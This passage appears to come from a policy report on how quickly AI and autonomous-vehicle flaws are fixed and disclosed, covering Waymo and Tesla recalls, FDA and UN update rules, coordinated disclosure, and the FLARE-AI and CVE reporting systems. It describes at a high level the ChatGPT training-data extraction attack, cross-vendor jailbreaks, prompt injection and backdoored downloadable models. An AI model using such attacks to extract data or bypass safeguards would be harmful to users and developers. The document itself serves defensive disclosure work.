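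Evidence that a repair has worked accumulates slowly when the failure is rare. If a car makes a certain mistake once every million miles, the company would need about three million miles without a repeat to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen. A fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive 150 miles a day would cover this distance in a week, but if only 5% of the cars had the new software, it would take more than four months. A partial release can therefore catch common new errors, but it can't show that a rare one has been fixed. Some failures also occur only in particular conditions, such as on a school day or during a flood.

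### Dates from the recall filings

The dates in the table come from the companies' filings, except for those in the last row, which come from press reports.

| Recall | Failure | Update began | Update finished | Vehicles | Does the company say it changed a learned component? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, towed pickup | 11 December 2023 | 20 December 2023 | 12 January 2024 | 444 | No, it mentions only new software |
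| Tesla, Autopilot | NHTSA opened its inquiry on 13 August 2021 | 12 December 2023 | 98.8% of vehicles by the end of 2025 | 2,031,220 | No, it describes new alerts and checks on the driver |
| Waymo, school buses | 22 September 2025 | 5 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | 3,067 | No, it describes a change in the car's priorities |
| Waymo, freeway construction zones | 11 April 2026 | 16 June 2026 | 29 June 2026 | 3,871 | No, it describes better recognition and new priorities |
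| Waymo, flooded roads | 20 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 (temporary limits) | Same day for the limits; permanent remedy not ready at filing | 3,791 | No, the limits changed maps and operating conditions |
| Waymo, closed freeway lanes | 11 incidents from 1 October to 9 November 2026 | Not ready by 30 November 2026 | – | 4,488 | No remedy to describe yet |

The filings don't show whether the company retrained any model. Better recognition of construction zones probably required retraining, since cars generally learn to recognise objects from examples, but engineers could instead have added a rule about cones. The recalls are therefore good evidence of how fast companies repair systems that contain trained models, but much weaker evidence of how fast they repair the models themselves.

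Waymo's first recall followed two collisions in Phoenix, minutes apart, with the same pickup truck. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so that it stuck out into the next lane. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), its cars may have predicted the pickup's movement wrongly. Nobody was hurt. Waymo began updating its cars nine days after the collisions and finished 32 days after them.

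Nine days is fast compared with the times in Project Zero's log, though Waymo was repairing its own product and had complete recordings of the failure. The rollout to 444 cars then took 23 days, far longer than the downloads alone would have taken.

The date of a recall is a poor measure of patch latency. Waymo filed this recall on 16 February 2024, 35 days after updating the last car. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) dates from May 2025 but covers only software older than a November 2024 release. The repair may also involve more than the driving software. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists a map as well as a software release among the defective versions.

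### The school-bus repair

In the US, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them.

An earlier update had caused the problem. Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. As Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains, a release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on. This kind of regression is especially hard to test for because the feature itself hasn't changed.

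Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. During October, engineers found the cause and wrote a fix. On 30 October, a safety committee decided to release it outside the normal schedule, and the rollout began six days later. Waymo updated the last car 56 days after the first known case. Police issued 12 citations for the behaviour in that time, the last during the rollout.

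The violations continued, and the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's complaint that five of them came after Waymo wrote to it on 5 November to reassure it about software updates. Some of those cars may not have had the update yet, because the rollout lasted until 17 November. But CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* describes another violation on 1 December, after the rollout had ended.

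A case from 12 January 2026 shows why new software may not be enough. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US transport accident investigator, reports that a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus. It then asked a remote assistant, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The car's own caution seems to have worked, and the repair might be better training for the assistants, a clearer video feed or a rule that a car must stay stopped whatever the assistant answers.

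In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had fixed the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the update.

The update may still have helped. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before Waymo replaced it, while the period afterwards lasted almost a year. If there had been 20 incidents in the first eight weeks and 30 in the next 50, most would have come after the repair, but the weekly rate would have fallen by about three quarters. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the real total isn't public, so these numbers are invented. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since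 March 2026. If so, later changes may have achieved what the recall update didn't, although some violations may not have led to citations.

### Tesla's Autopilot update

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver has to stay attentive and ready to take over. In August 2021, NHTSA began investigating 11 incidents in which Teslas using Autopilot encountered stationary emergency vehicles. The agency later identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part.

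The update came 28 months after the investigation began. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) shows that most of this time was spent on requests for information and meetings. Tesla never accepted NHTSA's analysis, but on 5 December 2023 it agreed to a recall "in the interest of resolving" the investigation. It put the new software into cars on the production line two days later and began sending it to existing owners on 12 December. The delay therefore came mainly from a dispute over whether there was a defect. For a trained model, the equivalent would be a developer and a researcher arguing over a severity rating.

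Tesla's remedy made warnings more prominent, added checks on whether the driver was paying attention, and suspended Autosteer, Autopilot's steering feature, for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. In the terms used for language models, this was closer to a mitigation than a repair. Tesla didn't mention any change to how the car recognises an emergency vehicle.

Tesla's uptake figures are unusually detailed. Tesla's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) gives the number of remedied vehicles at the end of each quarter.

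| End of quarter | Vehicles remedied | Share of the recall |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 1,821,966 | 89.7% |
| June 2024 | 1,917,593 | 94.4% |
| September 2024 | 1,982,431 | 97.6% |
| December 2024 | 1,993,517 | 98.1% |
| December 2025 | 2,007,492 | 98.8% |

Nine in ten vehicles had the remedy within four months. The organisations in Verizon's data did much worse, and the owners of Ollama servers did worse still. But two years after the rollout began, 23,728 vehicles still hadn't received the remedy.

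Installing the update also didn't guarantee protection. On 25 April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites crashes after the update and the agency's preliminary tests, and lists 20 crashes. It also cites Tesla's statement that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it. A car could therefore count as remedied with some of the protection switched off.

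Twenty crashes among nearly two million cars don't show whether Autopilot had become safer, because that depends on how far people drove with it before and after the update. When NHTSA closed its original investigation, it described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. More warnings might narrow that gap without closing it.

### Floods and freeways in 2026

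On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove in anyway. Waymo responded the same day by keeping its cars away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The restriction protected the whole fleet that quickly because it didn't depend on improving the cars' driving. When Waymo filed the recall on 6 May, it was still developing the permanent remedy, and NHTSA told it to submit an amended report describing it.

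Waymo needed two repairs to address how its cars handled freeway construction zones. According to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operations handled planned closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, started sending out new software on 16 June and began returning cars to freeways on 25 June. The last car received the update 42 days after the Bay Area incidents.

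Similar incidents began again in the autumn. Rivers reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) that Waymo recorded eight incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways, citing repeated entries into construction zones, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips across the country. Waymo hasn't published enough to show whether the June repair was too narrow or a different fault produced much the same behaviour.

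Waymo announced a second recall alongside this one, for cars that responded badly to police officers directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company completed the update for this problem on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall. A robotaxi recall can therefore cover a problem the company has already dealt with or one it can't yet fix.

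### Changes approved in advance for medical devices

NHTSA doesn't approve car software before its release, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most medical devices that use AI before they go on sale. A later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission. Under the most common procedure, the 510(k), the FDA aims to decide within 90 days, excluding time spent waiting for the maker to answer questions. If a maker wanted to retrain its model every month, the approvals would fall further and further behind.

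A predetermined change control plan is a way around this. Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on using them for AI in December 2024. The maker submits the three-part plan with the device.

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker intends to make, and whether they will apply to every device or vary between hospitals.
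- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update. It includes the results that a new version must achieve.
- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, and of the changes in combination.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out the listed changes without another submission, as long as it follows the protocol and the new version passes. The maker has to keep records that the FDA can inspect.

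The plan for a hypothetical program that flags possible strokes on brain scans might allow retraining on scans from more hospitals, provided that the new version finds at least 94% of strokes in a fixed set of test scans and raises no more false alarms than the old one. The plan might also cover a new make of scanner. It couldn't allow the maker to turn the program into a tumour detector, because that would change the device's intended use, and extending the program from adults to children would normally fall outside the plan too. If a retrained version found only 93% of the strokes, the maker couldn't release it under the plan. The maker also couldn't lower the target to 92% by itself, because a significant change to the plan generally needs a new review.

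Ordinary security patches often don't need such a plan. Under FDA guidance from 2017, a software change generally doesn't need a new 510(k) if its only effect is to strengthen cybersecurity, or if it only returns the device to its cleared specification. A patch to a file-upload routine could qualify. New weights would have trouble qualifying, because retraining can change many unrelated answers. A maker that expects to retrain its model against attacks therefore has a good reason to include retraining in its plan from the start. However, the plan would have to describe the attacks specifically enough for the FDA to assess the tests, so it couldn't cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

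### UN Regulation 156

UN Regulation 156 covers vehicle software updates in the European Union, Japan and other places. The EU has required compliance for new types of vehicle since July 2022 and for all new vehicles since July 2024. The United States doesn't apply the regulation.

A manufacturer must first show an approval authority that it has a sound system for managing updates. The resulting certificate lasts up to three years. For each update, the manufacturer must identify which vehicles should get it, check that it is compatible with their hardware and other software, assess whether it affects safety or any approved system, protect it from tampering, and keep records. Software that matters to an approval has an identification number, so an inspector can check which version a car should have.

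Over-the-air updates have additional rules. The car must have enough power to finish the installation. If the installation fails, the car must return to the previous version or go into a safe state. The manufacturer must prevent driving during the installation if that would be unsafe. Owners must be told what the update is for before it starts and whether it succeeded afterwards.

If an update changes an approved system in a way that affects its approval, the manufacturer needs the authority's agreement before releasing it. The regulation requires advance approval of the update process and a new review of some changes, but it doesn't set a deadline for fixing flaws or prescribe how to test new weights. The manufacturer has to judge whether a retrained component affects an approved system.

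### Approval in advance or a fresh review

The main argument for approval in advance is speed. If Waymo had needed a 90-day review after choosing its school-bus fix on 30 October 2025, the rollout couldn't have started until late January. A plan also sets the pass mark before anyone has seen the results, so the maker can't choose a convenient test afterwards. A fixed approval, by contrast, is a poor fit for a system that keeps changing. NHTSA made a similar point in its 2026 discussion of exemptions from vehicle rules, where it said that most automated driving operations evolve too much to fit conditions set for a vehicle's whole life.

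The weaknesses are partly statistical. If an inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing the agreed test by luck, a maker that tries 20 such versions has a 64% chance that at least one passes, assuming the results are independent. Small losses can also add up. If the rule allows each new version to score one percentage point lower than the last, ten updates could lower the score by ten points without breaking it. A good plan would therefore limit the number of attempts, use fresh test data and compare every version with the one the regulator originally approved.

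A fresh review could catch these problems, and it can use information that wasn't available when the plan was written. But a reviewer may be no better than the maker at finding a rare interaction. The September 2025 release passed Waymo's own tests, and it would presumably have passed if an outsider had run the same ones. Review would have helped only if it had added new tests, such as a large set of encounters with school buses.

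The better arrangement probably depends on the change. Advance approval makes sense for a narrow repair with a clear test, and fresh review for a change that gives the system a new task or lets it operate in new conditions. Either way, a company should be able to restrict its system immediately, as Waymo did after the flood. That would make a slow review less dangerous but more costly. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving at times when children were getting on and off buses, and Waymo refused.

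Both arrangements also need someone outside the company to check whether the failures stop after the repair. NHTSA had been investigating Waymo's school-bus problem since October 2025, but it did not open its query into the repair until 354 days after Waymo updated the last car.

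## Telling other developers, users and authorities

US carmakers must by law report safety defects to the road safety regulator. A researcher who finds a jailbreak has no such instructions, and a developer who receives the researcher's report rarely has to pass it on. Both usually follow coordinated disclosure, a custom from software security in which the finder first tells those who can fix a vulnerability and publishes it after an agreed delay. CERT/CC's *Why this guide* reduces the process to asking "what should I do with this information?" and "who else should I tell?" until there is nothing left to do and nobody left to tell. It can be hard to work out who else to tell about a flaw in a trained model.

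### The usual steps

In July 2026, agencies from the US, Japan, the Netherlands and the UK published *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (CISA, 2026), which sets out good practice for companies. A typical disclosure has six steps.

1. Private report. The researcher follows the company's published policy and sends a summary of the vulnerability, ideally with the smallest demonstration that proves it.
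2. Acknowledgement. The company replies within a set time, such as two to three business days. It keeps these reports apart from ordinary customer support, where staff may overlook them.
3. Confirmation. The company checks the report and judges how serious the vulnerability is.
4. Agreed delay. The company and the researcher settle how long to keep the details private. This period is called an embargo.
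5. Fix. The company shows its fix to the researcher, who checks that it works, and looks for the same mistake elsewhere in its products.
6. Publication. The company publishes a free advisory, usually with a CVE ID, and credits the researcher.

If the company stalls, the researcher can publish anyway, and this threat gives the deadline its force.

CISA and its partners advise against silent fixes, where a company repairs a vulnerability without mentioning it, because customers are less likely to install an update if they don't know why it matters. That reason is weaker for a hosted model, because users get the new version automatically. But other developers, whose models may have the same vulnerability, won't learn about it from a silent fix. And once the hosted model has changed, nobody outside the company can reproduce the problem to show that it existed.

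*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% offered no way to report a vulnerability. Only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI, and policies often excluded jailbreaks. A researcher who finds a serious jailbreak may therefore have somewhere to report it but not know whether the company will treat it as a vulnerability.

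### A case from 2023

The best-documented disclosure of a flaw in a language model's weights concerns ChatGPT. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, written by the researchers who found the flaw, gives the main dates.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 July | A researcher working on another project notices strange behaviour |
| 31 July | The team finds that long passages of ChatGPT's output match a public dataset |
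| 30 August | The team sends a draft of its paper to OpenAI |
| 28 November | The team publishes |

The team had spent about $200 in usage fees to extract several megabytes of ChatGPT's training data, including a real person's email address and phone number. In the strongest version of the attack, more than 5% of the output consisted of word-for-word copies at least 50 tokens long. The researchers compared the text with about 10 terabytes of internet material to make sure the model hadn't invented it. Standard tests had missed the problem because ChatGPT's later training hid what it had memorised, but the attack made the model reveal such text about 150 times as often.

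The team took 30 days to turn its discovery into a report and then gave OpenAI the customary 90 days before publishing. The dates don't show when in those 90 days OpenAI acted, so they give only an upper limit on how long the mitigation took. After publication, 404 Media's *Google Researchers' Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* reported that ChatGPT refused the request when 404 Media tried the attack. But The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* describes one informal test that apparently still triggered the behaviour in a copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo on Microsoft's Azure cloud. One would expect this result if OpenAI had added a block to ChatGPT without changing the model's weights.

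According to 404 Media, the researchers wrote, "We believe it is now safe to share this finding". They also argued that blocking their attack did not fix the vulnerability, because the model had still memorised the data and a different attack might extract it. Both claims can be true only if it is safe to publish once an attack is blocked, even if the vulnerability remains. If the researchers had waited for a fix, they would have needed a new model that hadn't memorised private data, and they might never have published.

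The team also sent early drafts to the developers of the five public model families it had studied: GPT-Neo, Falcon, RedPajama, Mistral and LLaMA. Those developers could use the findings to train better models, but they couldn't remove memorised text from copies people had already downloaded.

### When one attack works on many products

Developers train their models on similar data with similar methods, so an attack on one model often works on others. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel call such flaws transferable and add that researchers often report them to only one developer, or to nobody.

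According to LayerX, only one of the six vendors affected by its AI browser finding had fixed the flaw, so no single publication date suits all six. Publishing after the first fix puts the other vendors' users at risk, but if the researchers wait for the last fix, a company that never answers can keep every other vendor's customers from learning about the flaw.

AI developers are competitors, and *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that they share flaw reports with one another, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect a rival's model. The researcher who finds a flaw then has to work out which products to test and whom to contact. Companies that build on an affected model also need to be told, but the researcher may not know who they are.

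Telling more people about a flaw makes a leak more likely. If each recipient had a 2% chance of leaking it during the embargo, the chance of at least one leak would be 4% with two recipients and 33% with 20. Keeping the flaw secret is also risky, because attackers may find it themselves. If there were a 10% chance of this each month, the chance over three months would be 27%. These percentages are invented, but CISA makes both points about embargoes, and a flaw that affects 20 products carries both risks.

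Attackers can also learn more quickly from a published report than from most software advisories. Someone who reads about a software vulnerability may still have to write a working exploit, whereas a jailbreak may consist of text that anyone can copy. Leaving out the exact wording gives only limited protection, because an attacker could have a language model write variants from a general description, much as developers do to train filters. Lohn and Hoffman's advice to include working exploits therefore suits a private report to a developer much better than a public one.

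It is also hard to decide when an embargo should end if there is no complete fix, because embargoes normally end when the fix is ready. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) asked what "patching" would mean for AI and raised the possibility that everyone should presume AI systems vulnerable, which might make private disclosure unnecessary. That now looks too pessimistic. OpenAI fixed a vulnerability in ChatGPT Agent in one day after a private report, and even a partial mitigation can protect many people if it arrives before the attack becomes public.

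### Warn users now or wait?

The case for telling users early is strongest when they can protect themselves, for instance by switching off a feature that an attacker could misuse. *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, a working paper on Stanford University's website, warns that too many organisations adopt machine learning without knowing about its vulnerabilities.

Delaying a warning makes more sense when the warning would help only attackers. Ordinary users can do nothing about a jailbreak that gives somebody else instructions for a cyberattack. The developer of a hosted model can add a filter, which may take only a few days. Keeping the jailbreak quiet for that long could prevent a lot of harm.

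The right order therefore depends on who can act on the news. If a downloaded model contains a backdoor, only the people running the model can switch it off, so they should be told immediately. For prompt injection, a developer could tell customers early which features to disable and keep the method private for longer. For a jailbreak of hosted models, the researcher should privately tell every affected developer first. Jailbreaks of downloaded models are the hardest case. Many copies will never be repaired, so delaying publication of the method only postpones the resulting harm. If the possible harm is severe, it may be better never to publish the method.

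Project Zero's early notices about software warn of a flaw without giving the details. The same approach could work for models, but even a bare warning carries some risk, because announcing that a universal jailbreak exists tells attackers that it is worth looking for one.

A single 90-day deadline also fits models poorly. It is too long for a filter that a developer can install in three days, and may be too short for a repair that has to wait for the next model. Two deadlines would fit better, a short one for the mitigation and a longer one for repairing the weights. The researcher could then publish a warning after the first and decide whether to publish the details after the second.

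### An independent panel for disputed flaws

Disclosure stops at the confirmation step if the developer decides the reported behaviour isn't a flaw. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, propose a way to settle such disputes. Their process begins with an expanded model card, a public document that describes a model. The developer would use the card to state the system's intent (what it should do, with measurable targets where possible) and its scope (what it covers, and which known problems the developer can't or won't fix within a year).

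A person who finds a flaw would submit sample inputs, the outputs the model should not have produced, and an explanation of how they contradict the card. The developer would check first whether the samples support the claim, and then whether the behaviour falls within the scope and violates the intent. If the developer rejected the report, the person could appeal to a panel of independent adjudicators. After a report was accepted, automated tests would rerun the same samples on later versions in case the flaw came back.

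The panel of adjudicators is most useful when only the developer has the evidence needed to settle a dispute. Suppose a researcher submits 200 of a hiring model's answers to show that it is biased, and the developer replies that the researcher picked unusual cases. The panel could look at confidential data that the developer wouldn't show the researcher, and decide whether a fairer sample shows the same bias.

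Statistics matter because everyone expects a model to make some mistakes. A vendor learns very little from one spam message that gets past its email filter, and much more from a simple recipe for getting any message past the filter. Cattell and colleagues would want the process to focus on reports like the recipe.

The main weakness is that developers write their own cards. In one of the paper's examples of an acceptable scope statement, the developer declares that a language model has no protections and that prompt injections are out of scope. This is honest and lets customers who read it take precautions, but it also lets the developer exclude the vulnerability that is hardest to fix. The proposal partly addresses this with a rule that a purpose comes into scope once enough people use the model for it, even if the developer never intended it. The panel could also decide that a harmful flaw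 outside the scope should be published.

Cattell and colleagues planned to test the process in August 2024 at DEF CON 32, a large hacker conference. Longpre and colleagues, who include Ghosh, later reported that participants wrote statistically valid reports, that an independent panel handled disputes, and that the trial showed the process was feasible. However, a conference is an easier setting than normal business because the developer has already agreed to take part and the adjudicators are waiting for cases.

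### Legal protection and a coordination centre

Some researchers keep quiet because they fear legal trouble. A developer's terms of service may prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and a script that tries a jailbreak 300 times could count as automatic data collection. Longpre and Appel summarise a paper with 34 authors that asks developers to offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow the rules. They also want developers to pay for reports of safety flaws as well as security flaws.

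CISA and its partners also recommend safe harbours, and their guide offers sample wording in which the company says that it considers research under its policy authorised, won't sue over it, and will make this authorisation known if somebody else sues. AI developers should be more careful about copying the guide's examples of prohibited activities, which include repeatedly accessing a system. That rule is reasonable for a researcher who has broken into a bank's server, but applied literally to a chatbot, it could forbid the repeated attempts needed to measure an attack success rate.

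A company's promise also doesn't change the law. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the disclosure group disclose.io, notes that researchers could still be prosecuted under anti-hacking laws such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the UK's Computer Misuse Act. In July 2026 the British government again declined to add a legal defence for researchers to the cybersecurity bill before Parliament, saying the defence belonged in a later bill. In the US, a separate copyright exemption for security research comes up for renewal every three years.

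Longpre and Appel's other main proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center. Researchers would send it a standard report with the system's details, the time, the steps to reproduce the flaw, the policy it violates and a measure of how often it occurs. The centre would pass the report to everyone who needs it, including developers, hosting sites, app makers and government agencies. For sensitive flaws it would also set the date of publication and consider requests for more time.

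A central coordinating body would help in a case like LayerX's, because it would know which companies had responded and could set a common date. But it would also hold details of many unfixed flaws, making it an attractive target for attackers. It would need the trust of competing companies and of researchers who criticise them.

### What CERT/CC has learned from AI cases

CERT/CC already does much of this for software, and it published the advisory on Cylance's model in 2019. In 2023, the Carnegie Mellon institute that houses it set up a separate AI Security Incident Response Team. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* reports what two of the institute's staff, Lauren McIlvenny and Gregory Touhill, concluded after the team's first six months or so.

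Their main lesson was that AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities, so responders should adapt existing procedures rather than invent new ones. They found vulnerabilities throughout AI systems, not only in the models. They also found that the complexity of these systems made it harder to assess reports and trace causes, and that responders lacked adequate tools for finding vulnerabilities. McIlvenny expected that at least 20% of the team's structure would have to change.

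The first lesson depends partly on the team's definition of AI vulnerabilities, which includes ordinary software bugs in AI systems. Existing procedures work best for these bugs. The team was also new and worked mainly on systems that matter to defence and national security organisations, so its experience may not apply to a jailbreak of a public chatbot. The lessons date from 2024, but developers still have the same trouble tracing bad behaviour to its cause in the weights.

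Before the team existed, Spring and colleagues had identified a more basic gap, the lack of a clear line of communication between the academics who discover flaws in machine learning and the people who run systems that depend on it. McIlvenny still describes a version of this problem in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, explaining that someone who finds a flaw in one model usually isn't checking whether other vendors' products share it.

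### FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system released in June 2026, is the most developed attempt to close that gap. Before building it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. The table shows six of them beside FLARE-AI.

| Reporting form | Products covered | Required fields | Total fields | Allows anonymous reports? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
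| OpenAI's security form | OpenAI's | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic | Anthropic's | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google | Google's | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| CERT/CC | Any | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS (a catalogue of attacks on AI) | Any | 15 | 53 | No |
| CISA | Any | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
| FLARE-AI | Any | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

A researcher who finds an attack that works on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google has to complete four forms to report it to all three companies and CERT/CC. The forms have at least 30 required fields in total, and many of the answers will be the same. The forms also use different categories of harm, so a company can't easily combine reports from several sources.

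Longer forms don't always collect the most useful information. Developers told the researchers that they needed to know the model, its version, how the reporter accessed it and the reporter's location, but most forms request only the model's name. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the reporter has published the flaw or is about to, though recipients also wanted this information because it determines how quickly they must act.

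Between June and August 2025, the FLARE-AI team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine people from AI developers and 14 academics. Researchers who report flaws wanted a short form, while recipients wanted a detailed one. FLARE-AI is designed to suit both groups. It requires only six fields and shows others when earlier answers make them relevant.

The form begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question stops the normal process and directs the person reporting the flaw to the proper authorities, because even possessing or sending such evidence can be a crime. For other flaws, the person then describes the system, the behaviour and its effects.

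FLARE-AI produces a report in a standard format that software can read. The person reporting the flaw can either just download the report or choose recipients from a list of dozens of developers, agencies and databases. FLARE-AI suggests some recipients automatically, such as the developer of a model named in the report. By default, it keeps no copy on its own servers, which avoids creating the central store of unfixed flaws that a coordination centre might need.

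One possible recipient is VINCE, the platform that CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosure. According to Carnegie Mellon University, CERT/CC specialists review each report that arrives from FLARE-AI and contact the affected companies if it warrants action. They can also issue a CVE ID and a public advisory. FLARE-AI delivers the report, but people at CERT/CC still have to test other products and agree on a disclosure date, which takes longer.

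Little evidence of the system's use has been published, and nobody has yet shown that it shortens patch latency. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found, and their complaints led to clearer terms and more "unknown" options. Longpre and colleagues leave it to later work to measure whether the system increases the number of reports or helps recipients handle them faster.

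A form that makes reporting easier helps only if recipients can deal with the reports, and it could even lengthen some delays if they can't. Researchers who tried the system warned that it could flood recipients with near-identical reports whose prompts differ only slightly. Software maintainers already have this kind of problem. *Policy Pulse* quotes Anthropic as saying that some have asked it to slow its reports down because they need more time to design patches.

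### What the law requires

Some laws now require companies to tell the authorities about serious problems with AI or software. The table shows the main deadlines in Europe and the US.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Time to report | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | 15 days at most, 10 after a death, and 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 |
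| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | A serious incident involving one of the most capable models | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Applies to developers that have signed it |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | A vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, or a severe security incident | 24 hours for a warning and 72 hours for a fuller notice, with a final report later | In force since 11 September 2026 |
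| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident involving a frontier model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A safety incident involving a frontier model | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Most of these reporting deadlines start only when something has gone badly wrong. If a researcher privately reports a jailbreak that nobody has used, the developer generally doesn't have to tell a regulator. Under SB 53, for instance, reportable incidents involve death, injury or a greater risk of catastrophe. The Cyber Resilience Act is closest to ordinary vulnerability response because it covers a vulnerability as soon as the maker learns that attackers are exploiting it, even if nobody has been seriously hurt.

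That law applies to products with digital elements, including any remote computing they need to work. A model inside a phone app or a robot could be covered, while a chatbot that people use only through a website may not be. For an exploited vulnerability, the final report is due 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available, so a filter could start the 14 days long before the developer has repaired the weights. If the developer has neither, the 14 days don't begin.

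*Policy Pulse* reports that in July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a voluntary clearinghouse that carries out part of Executive Order 14409. Open-source groups and operators of critical infrastructure can use it to coordinate their searches for vulnerabilities, confirm findings, avoid duplicate work and decide which patches to distribute first. It could reduce the large volume of AI-discovered software bugs, but it doesn't oblige the developer of a vulnerable model to report anything.

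These duties add to a developer's work during an incident, and one report may not satisfy several regulators. Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI to coordinate responses, not to produce the filings that particular authorities require, so it doesn't solve this problem.

The deadlines in the table cover only reporting, so a developer could meet them all and still leave the vulnerable model in use for months. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will also require manufacturers to deal with vulnerabilities "without delay", but it doesn't set a number of days. CISA does set a repair deadline of three days for the most urgent software patches. That deadline applies only to the US agencies that install the patches, not to the companies that write them.

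## Recording AI flaws in CVE and other databases

An order to patch a vulnerability within three days works only if everyone knows which vulnerability it refers to. People usually identify a software vulnerability by its CVE ID, such as CVE-2017-9788 for one in the Apache web server. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) assigns the ID and publishes a short record that names the product and its affected versions, describes the vulnerability and links to more information. Many CNAs are software companies that cover their own products, while others, such as CERT/CC, cover products made by other organizations or people. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) give the purpose as letting people discuss a vulnerability with confidence that they mean the same one.

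Scanners, advisories and patching rules all rely on CVE IDs. As Spring and colleagues explain, a scanner that finds Apache 2.2.31 on a server can look up that version, find CVE-2017-9788 and recommend an upgrade. People usually take "known" vulnerabilities in US government rules to mean those in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which accepts only vulnerabilities with a CVE ID. The tools and rules that get systems patched can therefore miss a flaw that has no CVE ID, even if researchers know it well.

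CVE records are less useful for measuring patch latency. They give the dates when the CNA reserved and published the ID, but the CNA doesn't have to include the dates of the first report or the fix.

### Two thought experiments from 2020

Spring and colleagues asked what would happen if CNAs gave CVE IDs to learning algorithms or to individual trained models. Their example of an algorithm was gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting a model's weights step by step to reduce its loss. CERT/CC had published a warning that attackers can make classifiers trained this way give wrong answers, but had given it only an internal number.

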